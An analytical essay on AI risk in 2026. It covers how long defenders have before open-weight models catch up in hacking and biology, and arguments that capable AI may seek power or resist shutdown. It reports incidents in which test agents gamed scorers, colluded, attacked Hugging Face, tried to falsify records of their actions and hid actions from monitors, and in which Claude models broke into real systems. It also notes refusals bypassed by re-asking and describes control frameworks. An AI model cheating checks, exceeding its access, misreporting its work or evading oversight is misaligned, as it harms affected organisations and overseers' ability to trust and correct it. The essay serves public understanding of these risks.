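How much time defenders have depends on how fast a capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner points out that the frontier gets more expensive to reach, while any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A terrorist could use any model good enough for the attack, even if better ones exist.

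Toner, a former OpenAI board member, therefore thinks governments can't keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. According to an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear weapons controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is scarce and physical.

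Toner's alternative is to make the most of the adaptation buffer, the period when people already know what attackers will soon be able to do. This period gets longer if developers delay the spread of a capability, or if researchers predict the capability early enough for preparations to begin before any model has it.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what the preparations might include. They trace harm through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use succeeds, and the success leads to wider damage. Safeguards on models and restrictions on access act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three:

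- *Avoidance* makes a harmful use harder or less attractive. A company can keep its employees' contact details private, so that criminals have nobody to send fraudulent emails to.
- *Defence* makes the use less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to spot the emails and let only a few people open sensitive files.
- *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards. The company can keep spare systems and rapid repair plans, or plant false documents among the real ones.

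Bernardi and colleagues compare this to climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also build flood defences. Unlike restriction, adaptation doesn't stop anyone from using AI well. A country with good disease monitoring can let more students and scientists ask a model about viruses.

### How long is the buffer?

One broad measure of the head start is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that this lag had averaged four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

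An average across many tasks reveals little about any particular danger, so measurements of hacking ability are more useful here. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which found the lag of 4 to 7 months for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, used two types of test. One consists of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out how a program operates. In the other, a model must carry out an entire attack on a simulated network.

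| Measurement | Open-weight model | Gap behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Separate hacking tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Separate hacking tasks, AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking index, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The last row comes from a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dated October 2026. The gaps AISI measured were longer through most of 2025, so the buffer for hacking probably shrank in early 2026. But the later figure doesn't show that it is still shrinking.

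These gaps were measured on past models and could change suddenly. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The gap could also close immediately if someone stole a closed model. Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers.

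Open-weight models are also cheap to run, which helps attackers who want to try many targets. In AISI's test, a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far in the attack, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. It occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

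### Four months against fourteen

Whether a buffer of this length is enough depends on what people need to do with it. If a defensive step takes *T* months, the buffer lasts *B* months and people start work *F* months before the capability first appears, they remain exposed for

*T − B − F*

months, or not at all if the result is negative. The times in the table are invented but plausible.

| Defensive step | Time needed | Exposed with a 4-month buffer | Exposed with a 7-month buffer | 7-month buffer plus a year's warning |
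|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a browser and get most users to update | 1 month | None | None | None |
| Update every device in a group of hospitals | 9 months | 5 months | 2 months | None |
| Buy and store masks for all health workers | 15 months | 11 months | 8 months | None |
| Pass a law and start enforcing it | 24 months | 20 months | 17 months | 5 months |

Either buffer is long enough for the browser but for none of the other steps. Two more weeks makes almost no difference to any of them, whereas a year's warning protects the hospitals and the health workers completely. A seven-month buffer plus a year's warning would also cover the fourteen months that the hypothetical water utilities needed for their pumps. This is a strong argument for forecasting, provided officials act on forecasts.

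The table treats each capability separately, though the same people often have to deal with all of them. Suppose a hospital group's security team needs nine months to adapt to each new capability, and a new one appears every four months. After two years, six capabilities would have appeared and the team would have finished adapting to two. Toner says she doesn't like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

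This backlog is a reason to prefer defences that work against many threats. A hospital that can treat patients without its computers is safer after any cyberattack, including one that nobody predicted. Masks work against most airborne diseases. Defenders don't have to redo such measures whenever a better model appears, so they are often a better use of a short buffer than a response to the latest model.

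### Cyber security: finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic deliberately gave some defenders a head start in April 2026 by restricting access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and letting them use it early. The company had reason to be careful, since Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability and concluded that the model was a major advance at writing *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw.

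A full attack on "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated networks, requires 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in a later test it succeeded in 6 of 10. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results don't show that the model could take over a well-guarded company.

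Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among the defenders with access. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes part of the increase to the company's better methods of steering AI models and filtering their output.

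Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Software companies used to aim only to make exploits so expensive that few attackers could afford them, but Mozilla now hopes to find nearly all the flaws. That would be the end point of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, where defenders have covered everything.

The 423 repairs could be most of the serious flaws that remained in Firefox or a small fraction of them. A monthly count would be more informative. If Mozilla keeps searching equally hard with equally good models and finds fewer flaws each month, it is probably running out of them. Mozilla is also an unusually capable defender, with many engineers and a browser that can update itself.

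Elsewhere, repairs have lagged behind discoveries. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* reports that, according to Anthropic, the main difficulty had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. A serious flaw typically took about two weeks to repair, and at the time of the count developers had fixed only 75 of 530 reported issues (14%), leaving 455 unfixed. The low percentage doesn't prove neglect, because a count taken soon after a large batch of reports would be low even if developers were working quickly.

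OpenAI says its GPT-5.6-Cyber model found more than 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control over a computer's operating system. In August 2026 the company split its early-access programme, Daybreak, into one tier for defensive work, such as checking fixes, and another for authorised research into flaws and exploits.

AI may continue to help more with finding flaws than with fixing them. Futurum Group argues that defenders have no quick, automatic way to tell whether their work has succeeded. A developer can train a model on thousands of attempted exploits because it is easy to check automatically whether each one breaks into the computer. It is much harder to check automatically that a repair removes a flaw and leaves everything else working, especially in an old hospital system that few people understand.

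Releasing a repair for a flaw also makes anyone who hasn't installed it easier to attack, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw. Working out an exploit from a repair used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview did it without human help for 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs. From 21 repairs to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, it produced 8 exploits that gave a user with few privileges full control of the computer.

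Restricting Mythos Preview limits this danger only until other models can do the same. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox repairs into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The repairs were already public, but users hadn't yet received them. A large number of repairs therefore helps defenders only if they reach users quickly. A user who gets the update the same day has 423 fewer vulnerabilities, but a company that updates twice a year can stay exposed for months while attackers use the public repairs to build exploits.

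So far, early access to AI models has helped defenders who can find software flaws, fix them and install the fixes within weeks. It has helped much less at organisations that wait for someone else's update and take months to install it.

### Biology: defences people have to build

In biology, a better AI model may not help a defender against an attacker with a worse one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of models that predict how proteins behave. Even a very capable one might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one, because curing a poison is a different problem from making it and may be much harder. In software, the defender and the attacker look for the same flaws, so a defender with the better tool can expect to find most of what the attacker would.

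A defender who has found a cure still has to make it, test it on people and deliver it. Even the Covid vaccines took nine months to win approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

If 100 people have a disease and the number of cases doubles every week, there will be about 100,000 cases after ten weeks and more than 100 million after twenty. No real outbreak would keep growing this steadily, but a vaccine that arrives after nine months can't be the first line of defence. Detecting the outbreak three weeks earlier would mean an eighth as many cases when the response begins.

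Toner's suggestions for biology include better detection, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in biology and offers these as illustrations. All of them involve factories, warehouses or laboratories, so they take longer than changing software. But they don't depend on keeping AI models secret, so they remain useful after a capability has spread.

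DNA screening is especially attractive because someone who learns from an AI model how to build a dangerous virus will often still need to obtain DNA. Many methods require pieces of DNA that few people can make themselves, so most order them from a company. The company can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Screening may therefore provide part of the physical bottleneck that enriched uranium provides for nuclear weapons.

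Legal requirements for DNA screening are weak given its importance. President Biden's AI executive order led to US rules requiring recipients of federal research money to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told officials that May to revise or replace the screening rules. Even the original rules didn't cover buyers spending private money. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei was still asking governments to make screening compulsory.

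Many large DNA suppliers screen their orders voluntarily, which stops careless attackers. But a buyer whom one company turns away can look for another that doesn't check, or split an order between several so that no single piece looks dangerous. Attackers could also avoid suppliers altogether by using small machines that make DNA in their own laboratories. Covering the last few suppliers may therefore protect people more than covering the first few did. That favours a legal requirement over voluntary promises, although it would have to apply in many countries and include the machines.

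Defenders may also have less time left in biology than the general figures imply. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. If open-weight models catch up in biology as quickly as they do overall, attackers may already have that help without safeguards. Neither Epoch AI's index nor AISI's hacking tests measure how quickly they catch up in biology, so a four-month gap has not been established there.

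### Should developers release capable models openly?

Open-weight models shorten defenders' head start, but they give defenders tools that they control. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company, and the supplier can't withdraw it or change how it behaves. Researchers can study the models' internal workings. Small organisations and independent researchers who struggle to qualify for special access to closed models can download open-weight ones.

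According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

Supporters of open release also worry that without it, a few companies and governments would decide which hospitals could protect themselves and which researchers could ask about viruses. Bernardi and colleagues list wider decision-making power and less concentrated markets among the benefits of open release. The same concern is central to Buterin's programme. Anyone who agrees with Amodei that a company or government might use AI to seize power has some reason to want strong models to be widely available.

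The main argument against releasing a model openly is that nobody can undo the release if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. Open models have already caused harm, including sexual images of real people made without their consent and AI-generated images of child abuse. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

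The two sides are partly talking about different defenders. Delangue is right that a skilled security team can use a free model immediately, but most hospitals have no such team, as Papadatos points out. Open release helps society most where defenders can respond quickly, as with software that updates itself. The case for open release is much weaker for biological weapons, where a free model gives an attacker instructions today but a vaccine would still take months.

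Release dates can still matter for defence against hacking, though some people think it's too late for that. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer restrict powerful hacking tools to people with good intentions. If so, defenders need to hurry. But GLM-5.2 wasn't as capable as Mythos Preview, and each further advance starts another period in which defenders can prepare.

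The Chinese company Z.ai tried a compromise with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it delayed the public release of the model's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). By the company's figures, the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organisations register to use their most capable hacking models.

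Two weeks is about how long a developer typically needs to repair one serious flaw, and users must then install the update. Basing the delay on the progress of repairs would make more sense than setting a fixed period. For example, a company could wait until its partners had fixed most of the serious flaws the model found and the updates had reached most users. That might take many months, and competitors could release their own models in the meantime. If one company waited six months but another released an equally capable model after two weeks, defenders would have only the two weeks to prepare.

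## What if the AI system itself is the hazard?

Delaying a model's release gives people time to prepare for attackers who would misuse it, but it doesn't protect anyone from the model itself, which is already running on its developer's computers. Some critics therefore think that success against misuse gives little reason for optimism about misalignment.

A company guarding against misuse usually has better tools than the people misusing AI. A criminal with an open-weight model is typically several months behind the company's best model, which the company can use to detect him. But if the best model is the hazard, people or weaker models have to supervise it, and they may not recognise a harmful plan by a system that is better at hacking than anyone on the staff. The model may also help build its own safeguards, since Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May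 2026, according to Business Standard.

Amodei doubts that relying on many AI systems to keep one another in check, as people do, would be enough protection, because developers use similar training methods and may build most systems from a few base models. If one system's training fails, the others' may fail in the same way.

### Why a capable system might seek power

Yudkowsky and Soares make the bleakest version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

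1. Developers grow AI systems rather than design them. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, but they don't choose its goals directly and can't read them off the numbers.
2. Training a system to produce a result doesn't necessarily make it want that result. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, and people invented contraception. A system trained to be helpful may likewise end up pursuing something that merely went along with helpfulness during training.
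3. Whatever the system ends up pursuing, it can probably get more of it with more resources and less interference.
4. A system far more capable than people would win a conflict with them. It wouldn't need to hate anyone, only to use the resources that people need to live.
5. People wouldn't get a second attempt. They can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and a mistake with the first one that is strong enough would be fatal.

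In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that superintelligence built by anyone with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, launching it wouldn't be justified even by Bostrom's standard, which tolerates high risks.

The third step, *instrumental convergence*, is that systems with very different goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system that proves theorems and a system that designs drugs would both benefit from more computing power, and neither can finish if someone switches it off. Both would therefore have reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programmed in a survival instinct. "Goal" here means what a system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the system has feelings.

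A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could become more dangerous as systems improve. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of completing its task if it stays within its limits. If it breaks them and gets away with it, the chance rises to 95%, but if somebody catches it, the chance falls to 10%. Let *q* be the probability of getting away with it. A system that pursues only the task does better by breaking its limits if

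*0.95q + 0.10(1 − q) > 0.60*

which is true once *q* is above about 59%. A weak system with a 10% chance of getting away with it does best by behaving well. A stronger one with a 90% chance does best by breaking its limits, although its goal is exactly the same. Years of good behaviour by weak systems would then be poor evidence about strong ones.

People can accept this logic without expecting a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks the argument into six premises, including that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, and that some misaligned systems will become powerful enough to disempower humanity. He initially put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. People mainly disagree about how reliably developers can train a system to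 have the goals they intend, and whether they will find their mistakes in time.

### Do clean theories predict messy systems?

Amodei thinks the pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems badly underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about them turn out to be wrong. Häggström calls this a mixture of "it's complicated" and an appeal to authority. He says nobody denies the complications, but Amodei should explain concretely why they would make the outcome better rather than worse.

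Amodei does give part of one, in a passage that Häggström doesn't quote. He says models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text, and that later training seems mostly to select among these characters rather than create a new, single-minded goal. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so that it doesn't derive its methods purely from the goal.

In the invented example, this would amount to a penalty for breaking limits. The strong system gains about 27 percentage points by breaking them (86.5% against 60%), so it would stay within them if it treated a violation as worse than losing that much. Amodei reasonably answers the claim that disaster is inevitable, but his answer doesn't show that training will produce a large enough penalty every time, or that the penalty will last as the system becomes more capable.

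Amodei accepts a milder version of the worry. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in its training exercises but left it able to. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. This stopped when Anthropic told it that cheating was allowed. No simple theory of power-seeking would have predicted this, which supports Amodei's point that clean stories about AI can be wrong. But if developers can't predict such results either, it is hard to see how they can be confident that the odds are good.

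### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, with some of the models' usual safeguards deliberately switched off. It had started tens of thousands of *agents*, copies of the models that carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible to solve in the required way.

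METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents given impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could communicate with each other. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the AI platform.

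METR inferred that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept their cheating. They seem to have been worried about a check that OpenAI had never implemented. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, although agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to an extract in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

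This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents pursued a narrow goal, a passing score, by acquiring things that would help with almost any goal. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists shared infrastructure and login details among their reasons for joining the attack. But pursuing a better score is very different from seeking to rule the world. Some agents also risked failing their own exercises to help the group, which doesn't fit the idea that each was simply maximising its own score. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain this.

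The agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes GovAI's Sam Manning as saying that they wanted to cover their tracks and modify their "reasoning transcripts". METR, by contrast, found that the agents wanted to alter the records of their actions but didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That is mildly reassuring about their intentions, but a false record could mislead a human supervisor even if it was meant to fool the scorer.

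The investigation left the most important questions about intent open. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

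### Three breaches by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

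The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation; its malicious code ran on 15 real systems |
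| A newer research model | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also noted that the newest model had behaved best, but acknowledged that one good decision by one model is weak evidence of a trend.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revised this view. The company still blamed poor containment and monitoring of the tests, but it also identified two alignment problems, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. This less flattering account is more convincing than the original, but it is still the company's own. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR.

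Dangerous behaviour can be rare on average but almost universal in particular circumstances. It appeared in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, yet nearly all the OpenAI agents already on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. A company that runs millions of agents is likely to encounter such circumstances eventually.

A mistaken belief about internet access doesn't explain every incident either. Britain's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities, by models it had deliberately given access. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers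 broke out of tests, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. The problem is therefore not confined to one company, though a count of incidents isn't enough to tell how often agents misbehave.

Anthropic also investigated a possible cause, *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. The company trained a model on 80 real training exercises that allowed this, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated companies and repeatedly tried to get round monitoring. The same model before this training, and several publicly available ones, didn't behave as badly.

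Another AI model simulated the results of every action in this experiment, and Anthropic had selected the exercises because they were flawed. But the comparison with the same model before training is good evidence that reward hacking can cause this kind of behaviour. That is encouraging, because developers can repair bad exercises. The result also supports the second step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since training that rewarded success led a model to choose harmful actions to look successful.

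It is hard to tell from outside whether training has removed such tendencies. Models increasingly recognise tests, and Amodei reports that one behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state so that it no longer treated a test as a test. Written reasoning has also become a less useful guide to what models are doing. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that OpenAI says this was unintentional.

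### Can AI speed up safety work too?

Optimists reasonably reply that more capable AI should also speed up safety research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they were set to work on. If AI can do this reliably, the people supervising a powerful model won't have to rely on their own abilities alone. But mitigating a failure doesn't necessarily eliminate it, and the most dangerous failures may be ones that nobody has yet identified.

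METR's investigation shows both the promise and the difficulty of using AI agents to analyze transcripts. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it could not have done the work in the time available without them. But the agents missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the investigators could check thoroughly.

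GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved, so it had a conflict of interest in summarising the evidence. METR saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out.

The time people need for checking limits how much AI can speed up safety work, just as the wait for results in patients limits how much it can speed up medicine. If a safety improvement takes ten weeks of research and two weeks of human checking, even instant research couldn't bring the total below two weeks. Letting AI do the checking would remove this limit, but people would then have to trust the kind of system that the work is meant to make trustworthy.

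Capability research also speeds up, and it can move faster than the checks on it. Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training exercises faster than its systems could vet them. It stopped changing them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Its automated monitors had flagged some flawed exercises earlier, but human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the warnings. Better AI would help with this vetting, because a person can check whether a flagged exercise allows cheating. An AI system's claim that its successor has no dangerous goals is much harder for anyone to check.

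Amodei seems to recognise the problem. Business Standard reports that in a post on 25 November, he included AI systems used for alignment research among those whose autonomy may need limits. He is more comfortable with autonomy in areas such as driving and drug discovery.

### Doubts inside the companies

Some of the people closest to the newest models are worried about them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* (Daily Sabah) reports that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

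The sources said some of the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. If so, the problem is no longer only that models write down less of their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher who expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully".

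Outsiders can't check these accounts, because the sources are anonymous and the models are unreleased. But others have expressed similar concerns under their own names. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed in September with some of the warnings of a colleague who had resigned. In August, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). These statements make the anonymous reports more believable, though they don't establish how severe the problems are.

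OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, but that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The summer's attack on Hugging Face and three breaches by Claude support that point, since they all happened during testing. Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it, but its developer still has to control it, often with fewer safeguards than the public version would have.

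Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also warned in November that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, or of a superintelligence far more capable than humans. As Common Dreams reports, he said people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. He strongly believes a good future is possible, but thinks it will probably require the whole industry to leave its default path. The statistician Will Fithian agreed with the warning's main point but noted that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down, or that governments should make it.

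## Can companies and governments act as fast as capabilities grow?

Several AI companies promised long before Wang's warning that they would hold back in certain circumstances. They put these promises in their safety frameworks, which generally work in four steps:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as enabling someone with a biology degree to produce a known pathogen.
2. It tests new models for signs of that capability.
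3. It decides in advance which protections a model with that capability will need, such as filters or tighter security for its weights.
4. If a model reaches the threshold before the protections are ready, the developer stops training it or doesn't release it.

OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra followed this kind of procedure.

Protections take time to build, so the threshold has to be well below the level that is actually dangerous. If a capability doubles every *d* months, tests are *t* months apart and protections take *b* months to build, the developer has to start building once the capability reaches

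*dangerous level × 2^(−(t + b)/d)*

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. The length of tasks the model can complete doubles every four months. The developer tests every three months and needs six months to put protections in place, so it should start work on them when the model can complete tasks of about 8 hours. Then AI speeds up the research, and the doubling time falls to two months. The model now gets from 8-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks in about four and a half months. Three of those months could pass before the next test, leaving six weeks to put the protections in place. The developer should have started when the model could complete tasks of just under two hours. Because it didn't, the only protection left is its promise to stop.

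### Why a company might not keep its promise

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have equally good models and unfinished protections. If both pause or both carry on, they split a market worth 100. If only one carries on, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each developer that carries on raises the chance of an accident by ten percentage points, and an accident would cost each of them 100. The table shows their results after subtracting this expected cost, with Alder's first.

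| | Birch pauses | Birch carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| Alder carries on | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

Alder gains 20 by carrying on instead of pausing, whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. So both carry on and get 30 each, though they would each have got 50 if both had paused. The table leaves out harm to everyone else because neither company bears it.

Fear of an accident can change the result if the accident would cost each company more than 300, because each then does better to pause no matter what the other does. A fine of more than 20 for carrying on would also work, but if the authorities catch only half of those who break the rule, the fine has to exceed 40. A company with a long lead might lose so few customers during a pause that it can afford one.

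*Pacing the Frontier* is a July 2026 statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, in a February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Amodei's view that rivals would soon fill the gap left by a company that paused. In the game, a company that pauses alone gets 10 instead of 30 and still faces the danger from its rival.

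Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new condition is weakest in a close race, because nobody has a significant lead. People also need it most then, because companies are most tempted to cut corners.

Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how the company would notice this or why it would then stop. A threshold set in advance was supposed to address that problem by taking the decision away from people who have just spent a fortune on the model. The rewritten policy relies more on published risk reports. Mowshowitz finds such reports revealing, sometimes embarrassingly so, but doubts that requiring them would stop a company determined to get around the rule.

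In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that competition can also push companies towards safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably helps to spread practices that require little sacrifice. But a long pause could hurt a company far more than a few good recruits would help it. Amodei also admits that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

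### The pauses of 2026

The headline about voluntary pauses was premature. In the next nine months, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back several times, though mostly after something had gone wrong.

| When | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training exercises for several weeks | Claude's breaches of three organisations |
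| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | A model got round limits on its internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

OpenAI's September training pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company got teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October. It announced this only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research had described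 weaknesses they found earlier in the year in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

In September, Amodei proposed making restraint a general policy rather than a response to each incident. He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what many agents could do together (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

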